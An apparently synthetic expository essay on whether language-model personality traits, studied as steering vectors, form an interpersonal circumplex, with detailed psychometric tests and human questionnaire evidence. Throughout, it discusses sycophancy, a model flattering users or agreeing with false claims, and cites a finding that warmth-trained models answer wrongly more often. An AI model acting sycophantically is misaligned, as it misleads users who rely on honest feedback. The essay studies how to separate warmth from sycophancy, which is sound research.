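# Are the character traits of language models arranged in a circle or along independent axes?

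## What it means for traits to form a circle

The interpersonal circumplex is a circular map of social behaviour that personality psychologists have used since the 1950s. Its horizontal axis runs from cold to warm and its vertical axis from submissive to dominant. Traits such as gregarious, arrogant or unassuming lie around the circle as blends of the two. Researchers who study the character of large language models mostly don't use such a map and study one trait at a time. They find a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with the trait, turn that pattern up or down, and score the result.

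Suppose a developer wants a warm assistant that does not flatter. It should be kind to a user with a bad business plan and still tell them that the plan is bad. Researchers who study language models use the word sycophancy for telling users what they want to hear, such as by praising poor work or agreeing with false claims. If warmth and sycophancy are independent, the developer can raise one and lower the other. But if they are close together on a circle, raising warmth also raises sycophancy, and the developer has to find a third trait to adjust to compensate.

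*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer gave wrong answers about 7.4 percentage points more often on unmodified prompts, and about 8.9 points more often when the prompt also expressed an emotion. We would expect this result if warmth and sycophancy were neighbours on a circle, but also if they merely happened to correlate, and the two possibilities call for different fixes.

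### Two axes and eight positions

Harry Stack Sullivan, an American psychoanalyst, was drawing relations between people in circular form by the 1940s. *An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* (Mobbs, 2020) describes a 1948 sketch in which three arcs join two people, one arc for a force that drives them apart and two for forces that draw them together. After Sullivan's death, a research group at the Kaiser Foundation made the idea measurable, and one of its members, Timothy Leary, made it famous with a 1957 book. Leary placed eight traits around the circle, 45 degrees apart.

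The psychologist Jerry Wiggins found that Leary's traits were not evenly spaced around the circle, with some bunched together and others too far apart, according to Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) in *Evaluating the Circumplexity of Interpersonal Traits*. Wiggins set out to classify the English words for traits in *A psychological taxonomy of trait-descriptive terms* (1979), and the eight new scales he developed lay much closer to 45 degrees apart. This was partly by design, because he compared five sets of questionnaire items with an ideal circle and kept the set that came nearest, according to Acton and Revelle (2002) in *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria*. A neat circle in the scores therefore partly reflects which items a psychologist chose to keep, which matters when asking a language model to reproduce it.

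Each eighth of the circle is an octant, and each octant usually has its own scale. Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, give the angles, counted anticlockwise from warm:

| Angle | Position | Wiggins's name for the scale | Warmth in the blend | Dominance in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | warm | warm-agreeable | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | gregarious | gregarious-extraverted | .71 | .71 |
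| 90° | dominant | assured-dominant | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | vindictive | arrogant-calculating | −.71 | .71 |
| 180° | cold | cold-hearted | −1 | 0 |
| 225° | avoidant | aloof-introverted | −.71 | −.71 |
| 270° | unassertive | unassured-submissive | 0 | −1 |
| 315° | exploitable | unassuming-ingenuous | .71 | −.71 |

The harsher names in the second column (vindictive, avoidant, exploitable) come from questionnaires about interpersonal problems, which cover the excesses of each position. *Development of a Structured Interview to Explore Interpersonal Schema of Older Adults* lists the full set, including "overly nurturant" for an excess of warmth. *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?* quotes an item for the exploitable position, "I let other people take advantage of me too much".

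A circular arrangement of traits, or circumplex, still has two axes at right angles. Warmth and dominance can therefore be uncorrelated whether traits form a circle or lie along independent axes. The two arrangements differ in where the other traits fall. Acton and Revelle contrast the circumplex with simple structure, in which every trait belongs to only one axis, so traits cluster near the axes and the space between stays empty. In a perfect circumplex, traits are evenly spaced around the circle, all at the same distance from the centre, which means that the two axes together account for each trait equally well.

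If traits fill a circle evenly, the axes can also be rotated by any angle and describe the traits equally well. Psychologists can therefore use the circle alongside the Big Five, the standard model that describes personality by five broad factors, without contradiction. Markey and Markey placed two of the five factors on the circle, extraversion at 43 degrees and agreeableness at 317, almost a right angle apart. These two factors span the same plane as warmth and dominance, but along rotated axes. McCrae and Costa (1989), in *The structure of interpersonal traits*, concluded that the two kinds of model complement each other. For the developer, an evenly filled circle would mean that "warmth" and "dominance" are convenient names for two controls and that another pair would work as well.

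The circle arranges traits, and people need not lie on its rim. Acton and Revelle point out that people could be scattered over the plane in a bell-shaped distribution, with most of them near the middle. Likewise, a model's reply can be neither warm nor cold, and neither dominant nor submissive, without being evidence against the circle. Mobbs objects that an act such as killing, which is as dominant and as hostile as an act can be, falls outside the rim. That is a fair objection to using the circle to grade single acts, but it does not affect the claim about how traits correlate.

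Trait words could be blends and still need more than two dimensions to describe them. Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992), in *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*, agree that trait words tend to be blends, as the circle requires, but object that any one circle covers only part of the space of traits. Being organised or inventive, for example, has no obvious place between warm and dominant, and sycophancy might not have one either.

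### What an angle predicts

The circumplex earns its keep by turning angles into numbers. Write W for a person's warmth and D for their dominance, scaled so that each has a variance of one, and suppose that the two are uncorrelated. A trait at angle a is then the blend

T(a) = W cos a + D sin a

and the correlation between the traits at angles a and b works out as cos a cos b + sin a sin b, which equals cos(a − b). Real scales contain noise and some content of their own, so the usual form has a constant in front:

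r(a, b) = k · cos(a − b)

where k is 1 if the two axes explain the traits completely and smaller if they do not. With k at 1, two traits at the same angle correlate at 1, traits 45 degrees apart at .71, traits at right angles at 0 and opposite traits at −1. At 135 degrees the figure is −.71.

Markey and Markey gave short phrases to 501 adults and split the sample in two. In one half, the dominant scale correlated at .43 and .42 with its neighbours on either side, at .00 and .01 with cold and warm, and at −.64 with unassertive. With k set to .62, the formula predicts .44, 0 and −.62, which is a very good fit. The fit is worse at 135 degrees, where the formula predicts −.44 but the correlations were −.51 with the avoidant scale and only −.17 with the exploitable scale. The correlation with exploitable was similarly low in the other half of the sample (−.22). If sycophancy belongs at the exploitable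 position, the developer would want to rely on the correlation between dominant and exploitable, which is weaker than the formula predicts.

In the ideal pattern that Wiggins proposed in 1979, which Gaines and colleagues reprint, correlations fall linearly with the angle between traits rather than following its cosine: .50 at 45 degrees, 0 at 90, −.50 at 135 and −1 at 180. This pattern cannot hold exactly in two dimensions, because two traits that the axes explain completely and that correlate at .50 must lie 60 degrees apart, and eight steps of 60 degrees add up to more than a full circle. The linear and cosine patterns put the correlations in the same order, though, and many tests look only at the order.

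### Four structures that are easy to confuse

The circumplex has at least three rivals, and they differ in what they predict for the developer's three traits.

With independent axes, sycophancy has its own axis, at right angles to warmth and dominance. With correlated axes, each trait still has its own axis, but the axes need not be at right angles and, unlike in a circumplex, no rule relates the angles between them. The remaining alternative is a general evaluative factor, a single dimension from bad to good along which all desirable traits increase together and all undesirable ones decrease.

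*The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, 2001) illustrates the last idea with four words. "Cautious" and "timid" describe much the same conduct, but only "cautious" is favourable. "Bold" and "rash" differ in the same way. A rater who cared only about approval would put cautious and bold together at one end and timid and rash at the other. Saucier and colleagues note that the favourable ends of the Big Five factors tend to correlate, as if all five were partly descriptions of how good a person somebody is. A language model trained to be a good assistant could plausibly pick up a dimension of this kind.

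| Structure | Warmth and dominance | Warmth and sycophancy | Dominance and sycophancy | If the developer raises warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | sycophancy stays where it was |
| Correlated axes | any value | any value | any value | sycophancy moves by an amount that only measurement can supply |
| Circumplex, with sycophancy at 315° | 0 | .71 | −.71 | sycophancy rises, and extra dominance offsets it |
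| General evaluative factor | positive | negative | negative | sycophancy falls |

The figures for the circumplex assume k = 1, and the last column assumes that a model's behaviour follows the geometry of its traits, which is an empirical question. The evaluative row also assumes that dominance counts as good and sycophancy as bad. These assumptions may not hold, because dominance covers "domineering", a criticism, as well as "assertive", a compliment, and users may well enjoy being flattered.

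The column for warmth and sycophancy distinguishes the circumplex from the evaluative factor, because the two predict opposite signs there. Telling the circumplex from correlated axes is harder. Correlated axes can also produce correlations of 0, .71 and −.71, so a study of these three traits alone cannot distinguish the two structures. Eight octants provide a better test. They give 28 pairs, and the circle allows only four different correlations among them, one for each possible distance. Correlated axes could match that pattern only by coincidence. A circle and a general factor can also appear in the same data.

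### How a trait becomes a vector

Researchers can't correlate traits across people inside a language model, so they compare directions instead. At each layer, the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A trait vector is a direction in the space of these lists that is associated with a trait. The cosine similarity of two trait vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is used in place of the correlation in human data. If both vectors lie in a plane of warmth and dominance, at angles a and b, their cosine similarity is cos(a − b).

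A widely used recipe for finding trait vectors comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025 under the name persona vectors. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the steps. For each trait there are five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it to hold the trait back. Running every prompt with 20 questions likely to bring the trait out gives 200 responses. For each response the researchers record the activations at one layer and average them over all the tokens of the response. They then average over the responses that came from trait prompts, do the same for the neutral ones, and subtract:

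v = mean(trait responses) − mean(neutral responses)

A model prompted to show a trait may not show it, so a second language model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) keeps only responses that score above 70 or below 30, and drops any trait with fewer than ten such responses at either end. Of 414 traits, 385 passed this filter and a check on the test scenarios.

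To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes, changing each activation h to h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The judge then scores the model's responses to questions that weren't used to extract the vector. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering makes the text incoherent, and that this happens sooner when amplifying a trait than when suppressing one.

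The choice of contrast affects any test for a circle. Chen and colleagues contrast a trait with its absence, while Geng and colleagues contrast two poles, such as joyful and miserable. Geng and colleagues also have the model play fictional characters known for the trait, because the bare trait word tended not to work for negative traits, and half of the interpersonal circle is cold. Contrasting two poles gives a clean signal, but it makes the vector from cold to warm the exact reverse of the vector from warm to cold, which guarantees the −1 at 180 degrees. Testing whether a model places cold opposite warm therefore requires extracting the two separately.

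The recipe handles one trait at a time. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, such as speculative and acerbic, and gets one vector for each. No step in the extraction measures how one trait relates to another. A model's traits may therefore seem separate more because of this method than because of anything in the model.

Other researchers have instead assumed that traits form a circle. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) scores messages for warmth and dominance and uses the two as example axes for adjusting a model's personality. *PsychAdapter* generates text for different sectors of the circle by converting warmth and dominance into extraversion and agreeableness with a fixed rotation of 22.5 degrees, although Markey and Markey put the rotation at roughly 45 to 60. Both systems take their geometry from human psychology, so text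 that looks right in each sector is only weak evidence that the model's own traits form a circle.

### Where sycophancy would go

A natural guess is that sycophancy falls in the warm-submissive quarter of the circle, because a sycophant is pleasant and gives way. *Distant and Distressed* marks off this quarter as 270 to 360 degrees, with 315 in the middle. When Mobbs sorted words by affiliation and dominance, he placed "worship", "honour" and "adore" in the extreme warm-submissive corner. Izawa and colleagues define sycophancy as "excessive agreeableness", and agreeableness is the factor that falls at 317 degrees in human data. But their definition doesn't measure where the sycophancy vector falls, and if researchers write their prompts with it in mind, the vector may land near 315 degrees because of how the prompts were written.

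Placing sycophancy at 315 degrees is a guess that needs testing, and there are reasons to doubt it. Wiggins called the scale at that position unassuming-ingenuous, but people who flatter are not usually ingenuous. Flattery with a purpose sounds more like arrogant-calculating, which is on the opposite side of the circle. Perhaps a sycophantic model has the unassuming manner without the calculating motive, or perhaps what matters is honesty, for which the circle has no axis. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) tries to break sycophancy down into a larger set of traits, the six factors of the HEXACO model of personality, one of which is honesty-humility.

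The exact angle between two traits affects how well a developer can separate them. Suppose the developer takes the warmth vector and subtracts the part that points towards sycophancy. If the traits lie on independent axes, there is nothing to subtract and all of the warmth remains. If sycophancy is at 315 degrees, half of the warmth remains and the new vector points to 45 degrees, so it increases the assistant's dominance as much as its warmth. In general, the share of warmth that remains is the squared sine of the angle between the two traits. That share is three quarters with sycophancy at 300 degrees, but only about an eighth at 340 degrees, where the new vector mostly increases dominance.

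Finding a trait's angle requires measurements at all eight octants. *Examining Schizotypal Personality Scales Within and Across Interpersonal Circumplex Surfaces* describes the standard method for human scales, which is to correlate the new trait with each octant and plot the correlations against the octants' angles. A trait that belongs on the circle produces a cosine wave that peaks at the trait's own position. The wave's average height shows how strongly the trait correlates with a general factor. For sycophancy in a language model, a peak near 315 degrees would support the guess, and a flat line would mean that sycophancy does not belong on the circle.

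## How a circle is tested, and what can imitate one

Psychologists have mostly tested for a circle by plotting the traits and looking for one. *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure* (Acton and Revelle, 2004) calls this the "eyeball test" and lists what a circle requires. The traits must correlate with one another, and two dimensions must be enough to describe them. The traits must also be evenly spaced and have equal communality, and the axes must be able to rotate freely. A trait's communality is the share of its variance that the two dimensions explain, and it equals the trait's squared distance from the centre.

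A developer doesn't need all of these properties. If the traits are unevenly spaced, their measured angles still predict how they will move together. A wide gap is a bigger problem because it leaves no trait to adjust in that direction. A trait with low communality has an angle, but most of its variation lies off the circle, so the angle predicts little. If the traits also vary along a third dimension, two of them can share an angle on the plot and be almost unrelated.

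### From an order to a formula

Louis Guttman introduced the circumplex in 1954 as an order without a beginning or an end. Suppose we list the traits in their order around the circle and put their correlations in a square table. Along each row, the correlations fall with distance from the diagonal until the opposite trait, then rise again, because the last trait on the list is next to the first on the circle. We can check for this pattern by ranking the correlations, without knowing the angles between traits.

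Michael Browne turned the order into a formula in 1992. In his model the correlation between traits at angles a and b is

r(a, b) = z(a) · z(b) · [β0 + β1 cos(a − b) + β2 cos 2(a − b) + …]

where z(a) is the square root of the first trait's communality, and the weights β are never negative and add up to 1. With β1 at 1 and all communalities equal, this is the formula k · cos(a − b) from the previous section. The constant β0 allows for a general factor that raises every correlation by the same amount. Geometrically it lifts the circle off the plane, like the rim of a cone.

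The later cosine terms in Browne's model let correlations decrease linearly as the angle between traits grows, as in Wiggins's ideal pattern, or follow some other curve. But each term adds two dimensions, so a set of traits can fit the full model well without lying in a plane. A researcher who wants to show that warmth and dominance are enough has to leave the extra terms out.

A quasi-circumplex requires scales to follow a circular order but, unlike a strict circle, lets the spacing between them vary, and often their communalities too. This can greatly improve the fit. The guide to circumplex, a package for the statistics program R, cites an inventory of interpersonal problems that fitted the strict version badly but came close to the usual standards for good fit once the angles of its scales could vary.

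### Counting predictions

The randomization test checks Guttman's order directly. The 28 pairs of octants consist of eight pairs of neighbours, eight pairs 90 degrees apart, eight pairs 135 degrees apart and four pairs of opposites. The correlation for any closer pair should exceed the correlation for any more distant pair, which gives 288 predictions. The correspondence index is the share of predictions met minus the share violated, so it runs from −1 to 1. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* (Locke, 2019) describes a questionnaire about how colleagues treat each other that met 283 of the 288 predictions, for an index of .97.

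To get a p value, the researcher shuffles the traits' labels and counts how many of the shuffled orders do at least as well. The p value does not depend only on the size of the index. Lasselle, Schelfhout and colleagues (2021), in *An examination of gender imbalance in Scottish adolescents' vocational interests*, tested six types of vocational interest, which give 72 predictions. The data met 60 of them, for an index of .67 and a p value of .02. Six types have only 60 distinct circular orders, so .02 is the lowest possible p value. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* applied the same test to language models' ratings of 1,636 Chinese occupations. The index was almost as high at .65, but the p value was .136, which means that about eight of the 60 orders did at least as well.

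That second result also depended on which occupations were in the list. More than half belonged to a single interest type, which changes the correlations used to compute the index. The same could happen with a language model if most of the test questions call for, say, a warm reply.

### A worked example

The six interest types come from the psychologist John Holland, who arranged them in a hexagon: Realistic (working with machines), Investigative (research), Artistic, Social (helping people), Enterprising (leading people) and Conventional (orderly work with data). They have nothing to do with warmth and dominance, but the table is small enough to check by hand. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, published the correlations for 4,545 German students and parents, using the initials of the types:

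| Distance | Correlations | Mean | .34 + .20 cos(distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (neighbours) | R–I .38, I–A .51, A–S .45, S–E .49, E–C .51, C–R .29 | .44 | .44 |
| 120° (alternates) | R–A .08, I–S .26, A–E .34, S–C .31, E–R .19, C–I .28 | .24 | .24 |
| 180° (opposites) | R–S −.03, I–E .31, A–C .18 | .15 | .14 |

The averages follow a constant plus a cosine almost exactly. The constant is larger, so a general factor (people who like one kind of activity tend to like the others) accounts for more of the typical correlation than the circle does. The randomization test cannot detect this, because adding the same amount to every correlation does not change their order.

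Of the 72 predictions, 63 are met, eight are violated and one is a tie, which gives a good index score of (63 − 8)/72, or .76. But the Investigative and Enterprising types, which should be opposites, correlate at .31, while the neighbouring Conventional and Realistic types correlate at .29. The Investigative–Enterprising pair is involved in five of the eight violations and in the tie. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the cosine formula predicts .14 and, with this many people, a correlation near .3 has a standard error of only about .01.

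So a circle can fit a set of traits well on average and still be wrong about a particular pair. Etzel and colleagues wanted to summarise whole profiles of interests, which depends on the average fit. The developer who wants warmth without sycophancy cares about one pair, and should measure that pair even if the full set of traits passes the test.

### How good the fit has to be

Confirmatory fit tests Browne's formula itself. Programs such as CIRCUM and CircE estimate the angles, communalities and weights, or fix them at their ideal values, and compare the predicted correlations with the observed ones. The most disputed measure of fit is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). It starts from χ², a measure of total misfit, and adjusts it for the sample size N and for the degrees of freedom df, which are the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model:

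RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df · (N − 1))]

Etzel and colleagues fixed the six types at even intervals with equal scaling and obtained a χ² of 428.25 with 13 degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of .084. They called the fit satisfactory. By the usual convention, RMSEA values up to about .08 are adequate and values above .10 are poor.

Some researchers who work with circles accept a limit much higher than .08. Locke treats values up to .13 as adequate, and his own questionnaire scored .12 to .13. Misfit per degree of freedom grows with the square of this value, so raising the limit from .08 to .13 allows about 2.6 times as much misfit.

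There are arguments for a more lenient RMSEA limit. Lasselle and colleagues obtained values between .11 and .14, but point out that RMSEA can be artificially high in models with few degrees of freedom, and theirs had between six and eight. RMSEA also tends to reject correct models in small samples. The guide to circumplex quotes the statisticians behind the usual limit as saying that it was "based on subjective judgment". I think these are reasons to trust RMSEA less for circles rather than to prefer .13.

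These limits also do not apply well to language models, because the formula uses the number of respondents and a set of eight trait vectors has none. A researcher can still compute the average difference between the observed and predicted cosine similarities, and extract the vectors again from new prompts to see how much of that difference is due to chance.

### Telling a circle from traits bunched on the axes

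Neither kind of test asks directly whether the traits avoid the space between the axes. Acton and Revelle looked for measures that do. They simulated 384 data sets whose structure they knew, some circular and some with simple structure, and tried ten criteria on them. Five failed. Of the five that worked, one was almost a duplicate of another, which leaves four:

- The gap test takes the variance of the angles between adjacent traits. On an evenly spaced circle it is zero.
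- The rotation test turns the axes step by step and checks whether the traits' loadings (their coordinates on the axes) become more or less concentrated on single axes. With simple structure, a turn of 45 degrees takes every trait from lying on one axis to lying halfway between two. On a circle, as some traits leave the axes others arrive.
- The variance test also turns the axes, and measures how much the spread of the squared loadings changes.
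- The Fisher test divides the standard deviation of the traits' distances from the centre by their mean. It detects a circle squashed into an ellipse, but it can't detect bunching, since traits bunched on the axes can all be equally far out.

Revelle writes in the help pages for his software that no single test separates the possible structures, but that the four tests together do so very well.

The cut-offs depend on the number of traits. If eight traits sit in pairs at the four ends of the axes, the gaps alternate between 0 and 90 degrees, and their variance is about .62 squared radians. With 128 traits at the same four points, nearly all the gaps are zero, and the variance is only about .07. Acton and Revelle simulated 64 and 128 items and found that a variance below .01 almost certainly ruled out simple structure. When the developers of circumplex repeated the simulation for eight scales,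 the equivalent cut-off was .35. A study of eight trait vectors that used the .01 cut-off would reject many real circles.

A large general factor can cause a different error, in which the variance test misidentifies simple structure as a circle. Acton and Revelle's remedy is to subtract each person's average score from all of their scores. For trait vectors, the equivalent is to subtract the average of all eight vectors from each one. This removes whatever the vectors share, such as a common baseline. It does not remove a good-to-bad dimension, which raises the favourable traits and lowers the unfavourable ones, and so mostly cancels out of the average.

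### What can imitate a circle

The simplest way to get a circle is to choose traits that form one. Locke began with 204 statements about behaviour at work, located each on the first two principal components (the two directions along which the answers varied most), and kept those that fell clearly within each sixteenth of the circle. The regions of high and low dominance were sparse, so he wrote 24 more statements to fill them and selected again. The finding that 283 of 288 predictions were met comes from this development work. The procedure is sensible for building a measuring instrument, but it largely created the even spacing. The sparse regions in the first list are arguably better evidence of how such statements are distributed before anyone selects them to form a circle.

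A researcher can also build opposites into the set of traits. Suppose a researcher takes four unrelated trait vectors and adds the reverse of each, making eight. Each vector has a cosine similarity of −1 with its reverse and 0 with the other six. If the researcher places each reverse across the circle from its original, all 96 predictions that involve opposites hold and the other 192 are ties. The index is .33, even though the four original traits are unrelated.

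A single good-to-bad dimension imitates a circle even better. If each octant's position on the dimension equals its warmth, from 1 for warm through 0 for dominant to −1 for cold, and the correlation between two octants is the product of their positions, then 194 predictions are met, 30 are violated and 64 are ties. The index is .57, even though there is no second dimension. The Fisher test easily distinguishes this case from a circle, since it gives .61, and Acton and Revelle found that equal axes were almost certain only below .10.

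Traits can also lie in a row, with each one most similar to the traits beside it. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied this pattern in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They treated how often each pair of members disagreed over 669 votes as the distance between them, compressed the larger distances, and mapped the members with a standard method. The members of each party fell along a horseshoe-shaped curve.

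To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues worked out what happens when legislators stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. If x is a legislator's position, from 0 to 1, the first two coordinates on the map are close to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

Scores on the first axis rise along most of the line, while scores on the second rise to a peak in the middle and then fall. Plotting the two against each other bends the line into an arch, with moderates at the top and both extremes at the bottom. Psychologists call this the Guttman effect, after the same Guttman. Character traits ordered from worst to best could form the same arch, and a researcher might then mistake the vertical axis for a separate trait such as "dominance".

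The order test is poor at ruling out a row. If eight traits lie in a row and similarity always falls with distance, they meet 232 of the 288 predictions for a circle, an index of .61. Six traits in such a row meet 57 of 72, the same number that Lasselle and colleagues report for young men and for young women separately. Their types probably do form a circle. In a row, the two end types would be neighbours on the supposed circle but have the lowest correlation of all, and in the full sample no pair of neighbours correlates below .32. Establishing this requires checking the individual pairs.

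Component analysis can produce waves from data that contain none. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that signals that merely change smoothly, or are shifted copies of one another, yield principal components that oscillate. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted copies. If every neuron responds with the same bump z(t) at a slightly different time, a response shifted by τ is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). The analysis therefore finds a second component shaped like the slope of the bump, even though there is only one signal.

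Two such waves plotted against each other can trace a loop. This artefact is unlikely to explain a ring of traits, because trait vectors are usually averaged over all the tokens of a response, which removes most of the timing information. It is a greater risk in plots that follow one trait through the layers of a model or the turns of a conversation.

Finally, a plot of two components is flat whatever the data look like. The share of the variation that they explain has to be reported with it, along with the sizes of the two components, which should be equal in a circle. For eight traits, the ideal cases compare as follows:

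| Structure | Order index | Share explained by two components | First component relative to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict circle with k = 1 | 1 | 100% | equal |
| Row of traits | .61 | depends on how fast similarity falls | about 3 times as large in the voting model |
| One good-to-bad dimension | .57 | 66% | about 4 times as large |
| Four unrelated traits and their reverses | .33 | 50% | equal |
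| Eight unrelated traits | about 0 | 25% | equal |

### The test for trait vectors

These methods do not require questionnaires. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity is Organized as Three Interdependent Gradients* applied the rotation and Fisher tests to a table of similarities between 109 maps of brain activity. It compared solutions with one to ten dimensions and selected three before testing for circularity. Tests of trait vectors should follow the same order, because testing for a circle in a plane makes sense only if two dimensions are enough to describe the vectors.

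A fair test would start with eight traits, one for each octant, fixed before anyone has seen their vectors. The researcher would extract each vector against its own neutral baseline, never against the opposite trait. The prompts should describe behaviour without implying traits from the neighbouring octants.

The 28 cosine similarities would then have to meet all of these conditions. Two components should explain most of the variation and be of similar size. The order index should be well above .61, the score of a plain row, and similarity should rise again on the far side of the circle. The gap, rotation, variance and Fisher tests should favour a circle at cut-offs set for eight traits, before and after the researcher subtracts the average vector. The angles should also stay roughly the same when the researcher extracts the vectors again with new prompts and questions.

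The test least likely to be passed by accident is predicting the positions of traits that were not used to fit the circle. The researcher would pick new traits that fall between the octants, write down each one's expected angle and its expected similarity to each of the eight octants, and only then extract its vector. If the traits lay along independent or merely correlated axes, there would be no reason to expect those eight similarities to follow a cosine.

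## Evidence from human ratings of interpersonal traits

Psychologists have run most of these tests on the interpersonal circle, using thousands of people and half a dozen questionnaires. The scales nearly always fall in the right order around the circle but seldom fit the formula for an evenly spaced one.

### How well the questionnaires fit

Acton and Revelle tested five questionnaires on seven samples totaling 4,455 people. The oldest was the Interpersonal Checklist of 1955, the first attempt to turn the ideas of Leary's group into a measure. Two were the original and revised versions of Wiggins's scales, on which people rate how well adjectives such as "cheerful" describe them. The other two covered goals in relationships and interpersonal problems. All seven samples passed the Fisher test and the tests for free rotation, so the circles were round and had no preferred axes. Five of the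 seven also passed the gap test for even spacing. The strict version of Browne's model, which requires equal spacing and equal communalities, fit poorly, with RMSEA values from .092 to .163 against a usual limit of about .08.

Later studies give a similar picture. Yik (2010), in *Affect and interpersonal behaviors*, gave a Chinese translation of Wiggins's revised scales to 655 students in Hong Kong. Weide, Scheuble and Beauducel (2021), in *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems*, gave 822 people the German version of the Inventory of Interpersonal Problems, the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. Locke tried his finished questionnaire about workplace culture on new respondents, 808 of whom described their organisation and 832 their team. The table shows the RMSEA for a strict circle, and then for a circle whose spacing can vary:

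| Questionnaire | People | Strict circle | Spacing free | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Checklist | 763 | .142 | .079 | Acton and Revelle |
| Wiggins's original adjectives | 716 | .163 | .111 | Acton and Revelle |
| Wiggins's original adjectives | 187 | .122 | .098 | Acton and Revelle |
| Wiggins's revised adjectives | 474 | .142 | .103 | Acton and Revelle |
| Revised adjectives in Chinese | 655 | not reported | .14 | Yik |
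| Interpersonal goals | 318 | .131 | .077 | Acton and Revelle |
| Interpersonal problems | 616 | .111 | .075 | Acton and Revelle |
| Interpersonal problems | 1,381 | .092 | .067 | Acton and Revelle |
| Interpersonal problems in German | 822 | .12 | .10 | Weide and colleagues |
| Norms in organisations | 808 | .13 | .15 | Locke |
| Norms in teams | 832 | .11 | .13 | Locke |

With a strict circle, the fit index was not below .08 in any of the eleven samples, and with free spacing it was below .08 in only four. Freeing the spacing improved the fit in every sample except Locke's, presumably because he had picked the same number of statements from each sixteenth of the circle.

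This table is a poor basis for ranking the questionnaires, because precise scales make small departures from a circle easier to detect. A low RMSEA can therefore mean that the scales were too noisy to show them. Wiggins's original adjectives have the worst RMSEA but some of the most even spacing on the gap test. Their scales are also the least noisy, with reliabilities of .78 to .92 in the larger sample, where 1 would mean no noise. The lowest RMSEA in the table belongs to a sample whose reliabilities were only .53 to .67.

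The order tests support a circular arrangement much more strongly. In Yik's sample, 285 of the 288 predictions held. Measured from warm, the dominant scale lay at 88 degrees, cold at 177 and unassertive at 264, all within 6 degrees of their predicted positions, even though the RMSEA was .14. In Locke's new samples, 281 predictions held for organisations and 274 for teams.

Locke's two main components explained 77.1% of the variance in the sample he used to build the questionnaire, and 74.2% and 67.0% in two new samples. The loadings followed the wave pattern expected for a circle. On the warmth component, the warm scale loaded .92, each of its neighbours .67, dominant and submissive close to 0, and cold −.93. The circle was a little squashed, though, with warmth explaining about one and a half times as much variance as dominance in the new organisation sample.

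Gaines and colleagues came to a more negative conclusion about Wiggins's scales. Among 401 students, a perfect circle fitted significantly worse than a quasi-circumplex. (Their abstract reports the same for an earlier sample of 132, but the difference there was not significant.) Their perfect circle fixed the loadings at their full values of 1 and .71, which doesn't allow for noise weakening the correlations. The quasi-circumplex held the four scales on the axes in place and estimated the rest. It shrank the circle by about a fifth and moved the in-between scales by no more than 6 degrees, so the perfect circle fitted worse mostly because it was too large.

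### Items chosen to fit

Like Locke, Wiggins chose items for their place on the circle, and he described his procedure as "trial and error". *Psychometric and Geometric Characteristics of the Revised Interpersonal Adjective Scales (IAS-R)* describes how the researchers cut 128 adjectives to 64 for the revised version by estimating where each one lay on the circle. Gaines and colleagues agreed in principle with an anonymous reviewer who told them that the measures, not the traits, meet the assumptions of a circle.

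The circles reappear in new samples and in translation, as Locke and Yik found, so luck in the first sample does not explain them. This only partly answers the objection, because items picked for their positions will tend to keep those positions wherever the words keep their meanings.

Questionnaires whose items were less heavily selected to fit a circle provide better evidence of whether interpersonal traits form one. The Interpersonal Checklist was not tailored to the formal requirements of a circumplex, and it failed the gap test badly, with a variance of .32 against a cut-off of .14. It still passed the tests for roundness and free rotation. The Inventory of Interpersonal Problems began as 127 complaints that outpatients often brought to short-term therapy, and its first six scales were not based on a circle. Researchers nevertheless found two dimensions in it that resembled dominance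 and friendliness, and only then picked 64 items to fill the circle's octants.

So much of the even spacing probably comes from how the traits were selected, but the two dimensions and the blends between them do not seem to. A developer who uses a list of traits that were not selected this way will probably find gaps and clusters.

### The general distress factor

On the problems inventory, unlike with Wiggins's adjectives, people who report one kind of interpersonal problem tend to report the others too, including the opposite one. Wendt, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems*, measured this in four samples: 5,400 people seeking therapy in Germany, 491 patients and healthy volunteers in London, and 656 patients and 712 students in Pittsburgh. A general distress factor accounted for 69% to 76% of the variance the eight scales shared, leaving only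 about a quarter for warmth and dominance together.

Once the model includes distress, a perfect circle describes the rest fairly well. Wendt and colleagues obtained an RMSEA of .075 to .111 and a comparative fit index (CFI) of .938 to .957. The CFI compares a model with one in which nothing correlates. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least .90 or .95.

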